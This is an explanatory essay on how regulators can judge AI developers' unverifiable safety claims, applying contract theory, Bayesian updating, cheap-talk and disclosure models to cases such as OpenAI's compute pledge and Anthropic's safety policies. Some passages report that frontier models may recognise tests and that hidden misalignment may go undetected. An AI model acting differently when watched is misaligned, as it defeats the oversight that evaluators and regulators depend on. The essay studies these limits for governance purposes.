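# How regulators can judge AI developers' safety claims that they cannot check

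## Which safety claims a regulator cannot check, and why

Companies that develop advanced AI models tell governments that their models are safe, that they spend enough on safety, and that they will stop if danger appears. Many of these claims are unverifiable, meaning that a regulator or court cannot establish whether they are true or false when it has to act on them. The developer usually knows more than the regulator about what it is claiming. Economists call this asymmetric information and have studied it for decades in the markets for insurance, credit and used cars. Much of what they found applies to a regulator deciding whether to permit an AI model's release.

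OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made one such claim in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing capacity, which in practice means access to specialised chips. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the journalist Kahn (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that share, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not answer Kahn's questions. Its internal allocation records would be better evidence than anonymous testimony, but even they might not settle whether OpenAI broke the promise, because one of Kahn's sources said nobody had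 decided how to count the 20%.

That source listed several readings of the promise. Let 100 units stand for a year's output of the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The promise could mean 20 units every year, 5 units every year, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. By the time the team ended, ten months in, these schedules would have required about 17 units, about 4, and between 1 and 2, respectively. A team that had received two units would have been far short of the first two schedules and slightly ahead of the third. The team no longer exists, but the four years run until July 2027, so on the third reading OpenAI still has time to provide the promised computing power.

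Three years before the pledge, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) brought into AI policy the question of which such statements outsiders can test. It defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. Developers had by then adopted many ethical principles, but Brundage and colleagues complained that outsiders had little means of checking whether developers followed them. Their six sample claims range from a promise to follow stated rules on data use, which an inspector could check against access logs, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is too vague to check that way. One of their ten recommendations was that laboratories measure in great detail the computing power that a single project uses. OpenAI's pledge lacked such a measure. The paper also concedes, in a footnote,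 that not all important claims can be verified.

### Five kinds of claim

Whether model weights are secure is a present fact, but the developer has good reason to keep the details secret. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public log of changes to its safety rules, which lists security controls it planned in October 2024. They include fake weights to catch intruders and a requirement that several people approve access to the real ones. Anthropic describes the controls only in outline, to avoid helping attackers. A regulator cannot tell from the list whether the controls work, and publishing more detail might weaken them. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports a more recent claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that by the end of November 2026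 the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure does not show whether the clean-up was thorough or many more issues remain.

Effort is harder to see from outside, because a company can label money, chips and working hours as safety when they serve another purpose. OpenAI's 20% is a claim about effort. So is Amodei's statement, also in Mathur's account, that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Payroll records could confirm the transfers, but not whether these employees get the chips they ask for, or how much of their work the company would have wanted anyway for commercial reasons.

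Developers publish safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Much of the content of these frameworks is conditional promises. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". When it starts and stops binding therefore depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the scenario applies. The policy defines "highly capable" to mean either that the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or that AI progress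 has doubled its pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and writes that it has been difficult to put into operation.

In an earlier edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic made a plainer commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, list a commitment to pause among the old policy's terms. The earlier commitment did not depend on competitors, though Anthropic still judged what was acceptable. Under either wording, a developer that intends to keep the promise can behave exactly like one that does not until the condition arises.

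Developers do not fully know some properties of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic bases the claim on four judgements. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and given its alignment assessment, and "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with adversarial training processes and given the processes it actually used. Together, these judgements can support the stronger claim, provided that they would not all fail for the same reason. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken more than one of the judgements.

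Evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes this point and cites research in which frontier models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy. Anthropic met the problem in February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

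Almost any later conduct can be consistent with a statement of intent. In Version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its specific commitments do not cover. If it then continues without pausing, it may have strongly considered a pause and decided against one. Minutes of the company's deliberations could contradict the statement only by showing that a pause was never discussed.

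### What a party observes and what a court can verify

Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties with different information, distinguishes observable facts from verifiable ones. A party observes a fact when it comes to know it. The fact is verifiable if the party can also prove it to an outsider with enforcement power, usually a court. For example, a householder may see that a builder did careless work but be unable to prove it to a judge. A contract or a fine can depend only on what someone can prove, so nobody can enforce a licence condition that depends on anything else, even if both sides know the truth.

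The members of the Superalignment team could see their own chip budget. Kahn's sources spoke only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back the shares of anyone who criticised it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never enforced this term and was changing it. A court can compel witnesses and records, but without a rule for counting the 20%, it would have had no standard for judging that evidence.

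Although a regulator that read Kahn's article had no proof, it had reason to trust OpenAI's pledges less. It could not have fined anyone on that basis, but it could act on its doubts wherever the law left it discretion, for instance in deciding how closely to examine the next release.

### Hidden type and hidden action

A developer may hide what kind of developer it is or what it does. Suppose that every developer is either careful or careless, and knows which. Economists call this hidden characteristic the developer's type, and the problem that hidden types cause adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where a policy priced for the average customer appeals most to people who know they are bad risks. A regulator that offers all developers the same terms faces a similar problem. Careful developers pay for safety work that the regulator cannot tell from a cheap imitation, so the terms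 most favor developers who skip that expense.

Moral hazard is the name for problems caused by hidden action. The textbook case is an insured driver who stops locking the car. Once it has a permit, even an ordinary developer may spend less on monitoring than it promised, because it keeps all the savings while other people bear part of any harm.

The story of the 20% could be a case of hidden type or of hidden action. OpenAI's leaders may never have cared much about the project, or they may have cared in July 2023 and then found other uses for the chips as they reassessed the budget each quarter. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after November 2023, when the board, with the vote of the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever, tried to remove Altman. Another said the trouble had been there from the start. The two problems call for different remedies. A regulator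 facing a hidden type needs something that careful and careless developers would do differently, while one facing hidden action needs measurement, or consequences that deter every developer from neglecting safety.

When no test can settle a claim about misalignment, the developer may not know the truth either, so the claim doesn't fit neatly as hidden information or hidden action. But the developer does know how hard it looked for misalignment, and that effort is hidden action because the regulator cannot observe it.

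### What time and access change

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly set itself the goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Nobody could check this in February because it was a forecast. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of outside searches between April and September. An outsider still needs the underlying data to confirm the result, because Anthropic designed the comparison, ran it and declared the goal met.

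Waiting will be less help in checking the delay that Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026, when it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. A January start will confirm the new date, but no later event will show outsiders that training would otherwise have begun in November. HuffPost Greece reports in *Anthropic* that the company may also extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Only Anthropic can judge whether that condition is met.

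Access helps most when the facts already exist in a form people can read. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program some American courts use to estimate the risk that an offender will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker treats the method as a trade secret, and a trained statistician who saw the method could assess it. Rost argues that full access to a frontier model's weights and training logs does not resolve the doubt in the same way. Rost drew this pattern from six cases rated by a single analyst and offers it as a hypothesis. A comparison with nuclear inspection supports it, because inspectors can count centrifuges but have nothing similar to count for an AI capability. They could count chips, though, and Brundage and colleagues pointed out that each chip performs a finite and known number of operations per second. Claims about the share of compute could therefore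 become checkable well before claims about what a model would do.

Giving outsiders access to the information they need to judge a developer's safety can also compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written in late 2024, Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2020 paper, asks how a developer could demonstrate that it is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need high confidence that the developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe by accident or through lax security, and that its statements about risks, precautions and uses are complete and accurate. They would also need to know that it has no present plan to harm others, and that they would see any change of plan early enough to respond.

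Brundage mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a sign of how hard verification is even for cars. Volkswagen had installed software that detected the official test and cut emissions during it. The regulators had the cars and a precise standard, but the test results still misled them.

Since 2020, developers have published safety frameworks and made voluntary commitments at the White House, and California has begun to require reports of incidents involving frontier models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 giving four independent assessors access, on terms he judges weaker than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Many claims are now more exact than the sample claims from 2020, but the models are also harder to examine. Brundage and colleagues attributed the difficulty of verification to complexity,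 speed and vague wording. They did not list the possibility that a model recognises when it is being tested.

### The release decision as a game

When a regulator cannot get proof of a safety claim, it can still ask who would make that claim and why. The terms used here come from game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices. The two main players are the developer and the regulator. Courts, outside evaluators and rival developers matter where they change what either one can know or lose.

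Chance moves first, making the developer careful or careless, and the developer learns which. The developer then decides how much to spend on safety, which tests to run and what to claim. The regulator sees the claim and whatever else the developer shows it, but not whether the developer is careful. It revises its estimate of how likely the developer is to be careful, then permits or refuses the release. An accident or a leaked budget may later reveal some of the truth, and the regulator carries its revised estimate into the next application.

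An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each type of developer and one for the regulator, such that nobody would gain by changing only their own. The regulator's beliefs must also be consistent with these plans, so if careless developers always copy something that careful developers do, the regulator cannot treat it as a sign of care.

Suppose that six of ten developers are careful, and that permission to release a model is worth billions but requires only a published safety framework, which takes a few weeks of staff time to write. All ten publish one. Economists call this outcome pooling. Careful and careless developers behave alike, so the regulator still puts the chance that any given developer is careful at six in ten. Now suppose that permission also requires an inspection of how the developer stores its weights. If the careless developers expect to fail, only the six careful ones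 apply. This outcome is called separating, because the regulator can tell the two types apart by their behavior. In intermediate cases, some careless developers apply and risk failing the inspection.

Dividing developers into two types is a drastic simplification, because a company contains factions and may guard its weights well but monitor its models badly. Even so, the example shows why sincerity alone does not make a claim informative. The six careful developers may mean every word of their frameworks, but the regulator learns nothing from seeing them published, because the other four developers published frameworks too.

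## How much a claim should change the regulator's mind

Most claims fall between pooling, where the regulator learns nothing, and full separation, where it learns the developer's type. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much such a claim should change the regulator's belief.

Suppose that 100 of 200 developers are careful and the rest are careless. Before hearing any claims, a regulator would put the chance that a given developer is careful at 50%. If 95 of the careful developers and 90 of the careless ones claim to follow a safety framework, then 95 of the 185 making the claim are careful, so hearing it raises the regulator's estimate to about 51%. If 60 of the careful developers and 15 of the careless ones claim that their safety team can block a release, then 60 of those 75 are careful, and the estimate rises from 50% to 80%.

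The calculation is quicker with odds, meaning the probability that a developer is careful divided by the probability that it is careless. A prior of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of careful developers who make the claim divided by the share of careless developers who make it. For the claim about blocking a release, it is 60/15, or 4, so even odds become 4 to 1, an 80% probability that the developer is careful. For the claim about frameworks, it is 95/90, or about 1.06. Because only the ratio matters, a rare claim made by 6% of careful developers and 1.5% of careless ones would also bring the regulator to 80%. The regulator can treat a year without an accident the same way, using a ratio that depends on how often careless developers also go a year without one.

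### How sure the regulator has to be

Let p be the probability that the developer is careful, B the benefit of permitting a careful developer's release and L the loss from permitting a careless one's. Refusal counts as zero. Permission is then worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

p > L/(B + L)

If L is nine times B, the threshold is 9/10. The claim about blocking a release brings the regulator to only 80%, where permission has an expected value of 0.8B − 0.2 × 9B, or −B, so this claim alone is not enough. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 9.

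According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced this kind of threshold to medicine in 1975, for doctors who must decide on treatment before the diagnosis is certain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing H with L gives the regulator's threshold. They add that few clinicians use the model, because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors apply. One explanation they give is that the original model did not explicitly account for how much patients mind the harms compared with the benefits. A regulator must likewise judge how large L is compared with B. If it judged L to be only three times B, the threshold would fall to 75%,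 and the claim about blocking a release would be enough.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent. A regulator could make the same mistake when defining "careless". Suppose one careless release in a hundred causes an accident, with a loss of 900 times B, and the rest cause no net loss. The average loss from permitting a careless developer is then nine times B. If the regulator instead called a developer careless only when its release caused an accident, p would already include the chance that nothing goes wrong, and L would have to be the full 900 times B.

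### Several statements from one source

Suppose a developer makes two independent claims, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Independence means that among careful developers, those who make the first claim are no more likely than the others to make the second, and that the same holds among careless ones. The ratios then multiply to 16, so even odds that the developer is careful become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. That is above the threshold, so the regulator should permit the release.

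If the second statement only repeats the first, every developer that made the first will also make the second, whether it is careful or careless. The second statement therefore has a ratio of 1, and the regulator stays at 80%. Developers often describe the same tests in a system card (the report that a developer publishes about a model), a blog post and testimony to legislators. A regulator that treated three such accounts as independent would multiply three ratios of 4, reach odds of 64 to 1 and permit the release at 98% confidence, when the evidence justifies only 80%.

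Many sources overlap only partly. For example, an outside evaluator may rerun the developer's tests with its own staff but the developer's questions. Suppose that, among developers that have already made the first claim, such an evaluator would confirm it for 90% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones. The confirmation then has a ratio of 1.5, which raises the regulator's probability that the developer is careful from 80% to about 86%. The regulator has to calculate the ratio for each new piece of evidence taking the earlier pieces as given.

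People find it hard to avoid double counting shared information, even when they know exactly how that information arose. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports an experiment at the University of Bonn in which participants, most of them students, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container from the reports of four equally good computers. One group saw the four independent estimates, which in one task were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with an average of 7.75. The other group saw the 12, then 10.5, 11 and 6, which are the averages of 12 with each of the other three estimates. Participants in this group could work out the original estimates, but anyone who simply averaged the four reports would count the 12 too often and arrive at about 9.9. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, and in nine of ten such tasks the two groups differed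 in the way that double counting would cause.

Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 on a scale where 0 means no double counting and 1 means that a participant ignores the shared source completely. With triple the money at stake, the median was 0.65, even though participants spent longer on the task. With only two computers and one combined report, the median was zero. The error also became rare when the same participants worked on both versions of the problem, which drew their attention to the shared source.

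The participants were students guessing at numbers, and nobody has run the same experiment on officials reading system cards. Still, the results suggest that higher stakes alone will not keep a regulator from double counting. The regulator could do more to prevent it by recording, next to each claim, the internal test or document the claim came from.

### Vague wording

A promise that a developer "may consider" a pause, like Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing", is consistent with almost any later conduct, so a careless developer gives up nothing by making it. Careless developers are therefore about as likely to make such a statement as careful ones, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A promise to pause when a model reaches a stated score on a named test is riskier for a careless developer, because the model may reach that score and others could then see that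 the developer hadn't paused.

Most published frameworks are more vague than precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

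Two developers revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but its August version said only that xAI may show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, and then replaced that with a comparison to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues point out that when no reasons are given, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a careful developer has dropped a badly chosen figure or a careless one has dropped a figure that was about to constrain it. They also caution that they scored documents, and that a company with weaker public commitments may do more in private.

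### Who makes the claim, and for what reward

The same claim can be stronger evidence from one developer than from another, depending on their incentives. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities. They suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies further behind face less pressure to carry out what they write. If the second explanation is right, a company that does not expect to build a very dangerous model soon can easily make a strict promise about such models. The regulator should then give that promise a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than it would give the same promise from a leader.

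Incentives also change when the regulator starts to use a claim. Suppose it begins to process applications faster if they state that the safety team can block a release. Careless developers notice and add the sentence. After a year, 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones include it, so the ratio between these shares has dropped from 4 to 1.06. A regulator that kept using the old ratio would believe that a developer that included it was careful with 80% probability instead of 51%.

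*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this problem for any decision-maker who relies on data that other people can manipulate. The decision-maker wants to know what each person's data would show without manipulation, but people also differ in their ability to inflate it. A search engine, for example, wants to rank websites by relevance, but some owners are better than others at tuning their pages to climb the rankings. The more weight the decision-maker puts on the data, the more people inflate it and the less informative it becomes.

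In Frankel and Kartik's example, the best weight to put on the data would be 1 if nobody reacted to it. People do react, so the decision-maker keeps re-estimating the weight until it fits the data it produces, which happens at 0.7. The decision-maker can do better by committing to a lower weight, perhaps 0.6. People then inflate less, and the data improves so much that a weight of 0.75 would now fit it. But the decision-maker must not switch to that higher weight, or the inflation will return. For a regulator, this means giving a well-written framework less credit than its current likelihood ratio seems to justify, and sticking to that policy.

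The result depends on the assumption that inflating the data does no good in itself. If regulators reward developers for claiming a strong safety team, some may respond by building one. Giving the claim less weight would then also weaken their reason to build one.

### Ratios that nobody has measured

The 60% and 15% used so far are invented. To measure them, someone would have to count how many developers make the claim in a group known to be careful and in a group known to be careless, and no such groups exist. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experimental study of how people revise their beliefs on AI recommendations, notes that the standard models assume people know the process that generates their information. For someone who knows that process, there is one correct posterior, and any departure from it is an error. A regulator that hears an unverifiable claim does not know the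 process that generated it.

A regulator cannot tell how much a claim should change its mind just by counting the companies that make it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, four more joined later, and twelve have published one. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. If ten of the twenty companies are careful, the twelve that published might be six careful and six careless. Careful companies would then be no more likely to publish than careless ones, a ratio of 1. But the twelve might also be ten careful and two careless, which would make careful companies five times as likely to publish, a ratio of 5.

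Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they tell a jury how strongly a fingerprint or glass fragment points to the defendant. Many of them report a likelihood ratio, which jurors can in theory multiply by their own prior odds. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayesian decision theory does not support using someone else's ratio, because every ratio contains personal judgements and the probabilities behind it are rarely known with authority. Researchers can at least test forensic examiners on prepared samples where the right answer is known, but regulators cannot test their own judgement this way because nobody can prepare a sample of AI companies known to be careless.

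Lund and Iyer identify one such judgement as how to weigh the different scenarios in which the defendant is innocent. The "careless" category also combines different kinds of developer. Suppose that nine in ten careless developers are merely sloppy and make the claim about blocking a release 10% of the time, while one in ten is deceptive and makes it 60% of the time, as often as a careful developer does. Together, careless developers make the claim 15% of the time, so the ratio is 4. If half of them are deceptive, they make it 35% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.7 and the posterior falls from 80% to 63%. An evaluator who gives the regulator a ratio of 4 has therefore already assumed how common deception is among careless developers.

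### Reference classes, ranges and worst cases

A regulator can base its prior on the rate of careful conduct in a reference class, which is a group of comparable cases. The class could be all developers of frontier models, companies in other hazardous industries or the developer's own earlier projects. A broad class offers more cases, but they resemble the present one less. If the rate is 30% in one class and 60% in another, a claim with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability to 63% or 86%, respectively. The choice of class then matters almost as much as the claim, and a developer will argue for the class that gives it the highest prior. The closest available data on careful conduct are the rates at which developers have kept past pledges.

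A regulator can also work with a range of priors and check whether the decision changes within it. A claim with a likelihood ratio of 4 reaches the 90% threshold only if the prior is at least about 69%, so officials who disagree over whether the prior is 30% or 60% can still agree to refuse. Lund and Iyer recommend a similar approach for likelihood ratios, in which the expert states several sets of assumptions, from strict to loose, and reports the range of ratios that each allows. But the range of posteriors may include the threshold. If the prior is between 40% and 60% and the ratio is between 2 and 8, for example, the posterior is between 57% and 92%. The regulator then needs more evidence or a rule, set in advance, for doubtful cases.

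Worst-case rules provide such a default by selecting the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. A theorem in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) covers a decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are related. When there are two possible states (the developer is careful or careless) and two possible actions (permit or refuse), the decision-maker gets the best guarantee by using the single best source and ignoring the others.

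Under the theorem, the regulator should refuse a developer who makes two claims with ratios of 4, since neither claim is enough by itself. Suppose the regulator instead permitted a release whenever a developer made both. If the claims were independent, 36% of careful developers and about 2% of careless ones would qualify, and the rule would gain about 0.08B per application. But with each claim made just as often, as few as 20% of careful developers and as many as 15% of careless ones could make both. In that case, the rule would lose almost 0.6B per application. Refusing everyone avoids that loss but forgoes the 0.08B gain if the claims are independent.

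Cautious rules can also shut out developers that comply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that sees only a model's outputs. It proves that a rule can deter every non-compliant developer and keep every compliant one only if every random mixture of non-compliant behaviours also counts as non-compliant. Checklists usually fail this condition. Suppose a model must average more than 60 points on each of two tests. A developer has two models, one scoring 90 and 40 and the other 40 and 90, so neither passes. If the developer switches between them at random, it averages 65 on both tests and passes. A regulator that closes this loophole by rejecting every result such a mixture could produce will also reject a developer whose single model scores 65 on both.

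Even a worst-case rule needs some facts. De Oliveira and colleagues assume that the regulator knows each source's likelihood ratio, but it doesn't know the ratios for developers' claims. If it assumes the worst about those ratios too, it treats every claim as having a ratio of at most 1, and at a prior of 50% it refuses every application, including those from careful developers. Using ranges is less drastic, because the regulator can narrow them as it learns which claims careless developers are willing to make.

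## What can be learned from statements, silence and chosen tests

Economists call a claim cheap talk if it is free to make and carries no penalty if false. A careless developer will make any such claim that might help it. A regulator can still learn something from cheap talk if the developer partly shares its goals. It can learn more from hard evidence, such as test results that a developer can withhold but not fake. But the developer decides which results to show and often which tests to run.

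### Claims that cost nothing

The standard theory of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In a simple version, an AI model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and the regulator doesn't. After hearing the developer's claim, the regulator decides how leniently to treat the release, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (no conditions). The regulator wants leniency to match safety, so a model at 0.6 should get 0.6. The developer wants 0.6 + b, where b is a small positive number. It doesn't want unlimited leniency, because an accident would hurt it too. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the leniency it wants and the leniency the regulator chooses.

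Suppose b, which measures how far the developer's interests diverge from the regulator's, is 0.05. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a developer with a model at 0.50 would claim 0.55. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.05 from every claim, the same developer would claim 0.60. No fixed correction would make developers report honestly, because they add back whatever the regulator subtracts.

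Vaguer claims can survive. Say that developers describe their models as "poor", "fair" or "good", and that the regulator responds to each word with the average safety of the models it covers. Let x be the cut-off between poor and fair, and y the cut-off between fair and good. The regulator's three responses are then x/2, (x + y)/2 and (y + 1)/2. A developer whose model sits exactly at a cut-off must like the two neighbouring words equally, or developers close to the cut-off would switch. The leniency it wants must therefore lie halfway between the two responses. At the lower cut-off, this means

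x + b = ½[x/2 + (x + y)/2], so y = 2x + 4b

and at the upper cut-off

y + b = ½[(x + y)/2 + (y + 1)/2], so 1 = 2y − x + 4b

With b at 0.05, the first equation gives y = 2x + 0.2. Putting that into the second gives 1 = 3x + 0.6, so x is 0.133 and y is 0.467.

| Claim | Range of safety | Width of range | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Fair | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
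| Good | 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

The highest claims are the least precise. "Good" covers more than half of the scale, so models at 0.50 and 0.95 get the same description. This happens because developers are tempted to use the next word up. A developer resists only if that word would bring it much more leniency than it wants, so the word must cover a wide range of safer models. Each range is 4b wider than the one below it, and Dean (2017) derives this rule for any number of messages in *Cheap Talk*. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, notes that a company in this position gives more precise information when it performs poorly. His example of vague good news is a manager who reports that a project is going well and gives no details. By the same logic, a regulator should learn more from a developer's specific admission of a weakness than from its general assurance of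 safety.

Even so, the three words cut the regulator's average squared error by about four fifths, from 0.083 to 0.016. A fourth word would not work at this value of b, because the four ranges would add up to more than 1 even if the lowest had no width.

As interests diverge further, the number of words falls. At b = 0.1 there are only two, separated by a cut-off at 0.3. With two words, the lower range has width (1 − 4b)/2, which shrinks to zero when b reaches 0.25. From that point every developer says the same thing and the regulator learns nothing. These results are upper limits on what the regulator can learn because, as Dean points out, there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores the message.

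The release decision in the running example has only two outcomes, and Smith works through that case too. Suppose the regulator permits a release if it expects safety above 0.5. With b at 0.05, a developer wants permission only if its model's safety is above 0.45, and it can honestly say whether it wants permission. The models whose developers ask for permission have an average safety of 0.725, so the regulator agrees. It permits 55% of models instead of the 50% it would permit if it knew their safety. The developer gains a little, but its request is still informative.

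A developer's unverifiable statements about safety, or "cheap talk", can inform a regulator only if some models are so unsafe that their own developers would rather not release them. If every developer wants permission regardless of safety, the regulator learns nothing from what they say, because they will all make whichever statement is most likely to win permission. Most developers are close to this position when a permit is worth billions. Cheap talk is more promising on questions where the developer and regulator have similar interests, such as which safeguards to test first or how quickly to widen access after a launch.

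A second audience can also restrain exaggeration. Smith describes a 1994 model by Gigler in which a company announces the level of demand for its product. A high figure pleases investors but leads a competitor to produce more. Neither audience could learn anything useful from a private message, but if the company needs to raise a moderate amount of money, both can learn at least the broad range of demand from a public one. AI developers face a similar conflict when they describe a model's skill at finding security holes. Calling the model weak may reassure the regulator, but it will disappoint customers who would pay for that skill. The regulator therefore has more reason to believe such a statement in public marketing than in a confidential letter.

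A developer that promises to pause if its rivals do, and then keeps training while they stop, could gain a lead over them. The regulator therefore can't rely on the promise in the way that villagers rely on each other in Dean's example of a hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins. Each villager privately knows how much effort hunting would take, and some may find it too much, so without communication nobody goes. If all of them first say yes or no, those who would gain from a successful hunt say yes, and everyone goes if they all say yes. Nobody gains from a false yes, because a villager who stays at home ruins the hunt for himself as well.

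### Silence about hard evidence

Cheap-talk models assume that a developer can say anything. Other models make the opposite assumption, that it can hide information but not lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* attributes this approach to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom, who showed that the freedom to hide evidence gives no advantage under the right conditions.

Imagine a test that scores every model's safety from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Each developer knows its score and can publish it, and the regulator gives each silent developer the average score of the silent group. If only developers scoring above 90 published, the silent group would average 45, so everyone above 45 would gain by publishing. Once they did, the average would fall to 22.5, everyone above 22.5 would publish, and the next average would be about 11. This process, called unravelling,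 continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

Smith illustrates the argument with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* and gives a short proof. If developers stayed silent below some score T, a developer at T would have to be indifferent between publishing and silence, so the average score of the silent group would have to equal T. But T is the highest score in that group, so the average must be below T.

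The same reasoning applies to evidence that is true but vague. When a developer proves only that its score exceeds 60, the regulator should assume that the score is barely above 60, because a developer that scored 75 would have proved the higher score. A regulator that only permits or refuses releases can apply this reasoning by refusing every developer that shows no evidence. Every developer with a passing score then has a reason to disclose it.

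People do not always infer that withheld information is unfavourable. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders paired with receivers showed them favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen. Regulators seldom get such feedback, because the facts behind a missing report may stay hidden for years. They could compensate by deciding how they will treat a missing report before any report is due.

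### What stops the unravelling

Publishing takes staff time and risks exposing trade secrets. Suppose these drawbacks are as bad for a developer as losing 10 points in the regulator's rating. Developers then publish only if they score above 20. Silent developers average 10, and a developer at exactly 20 would do equally well by publishing, since 20 − 10 = 10. Silence still suggests a low score, but the regulator can no longer assume the lowest possible one. If the drawbacks were equivalent to losing 50 points or more, no developer would publish and the regulator would learn nothing from silence.

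As a group, developers also gain nothing from publishing. The regulator's ratings average 50 whether or not developers publish, so the only average effect is that some developers pay the cost of publishing. Smith remarks that a company would prefer to commit never to disclose. This gives AI developers a reason to resist reporting rules before they know how their next models will score. The regulator has the opposite interest, because it has to tell good models from bad ones.

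A company can also withhold evidence more easily when outsiders don't know whether the evidence exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) set out to explain why managers withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. According to Smith, the explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager is hiding bad news or has no news, and a manager without news can't prove it.

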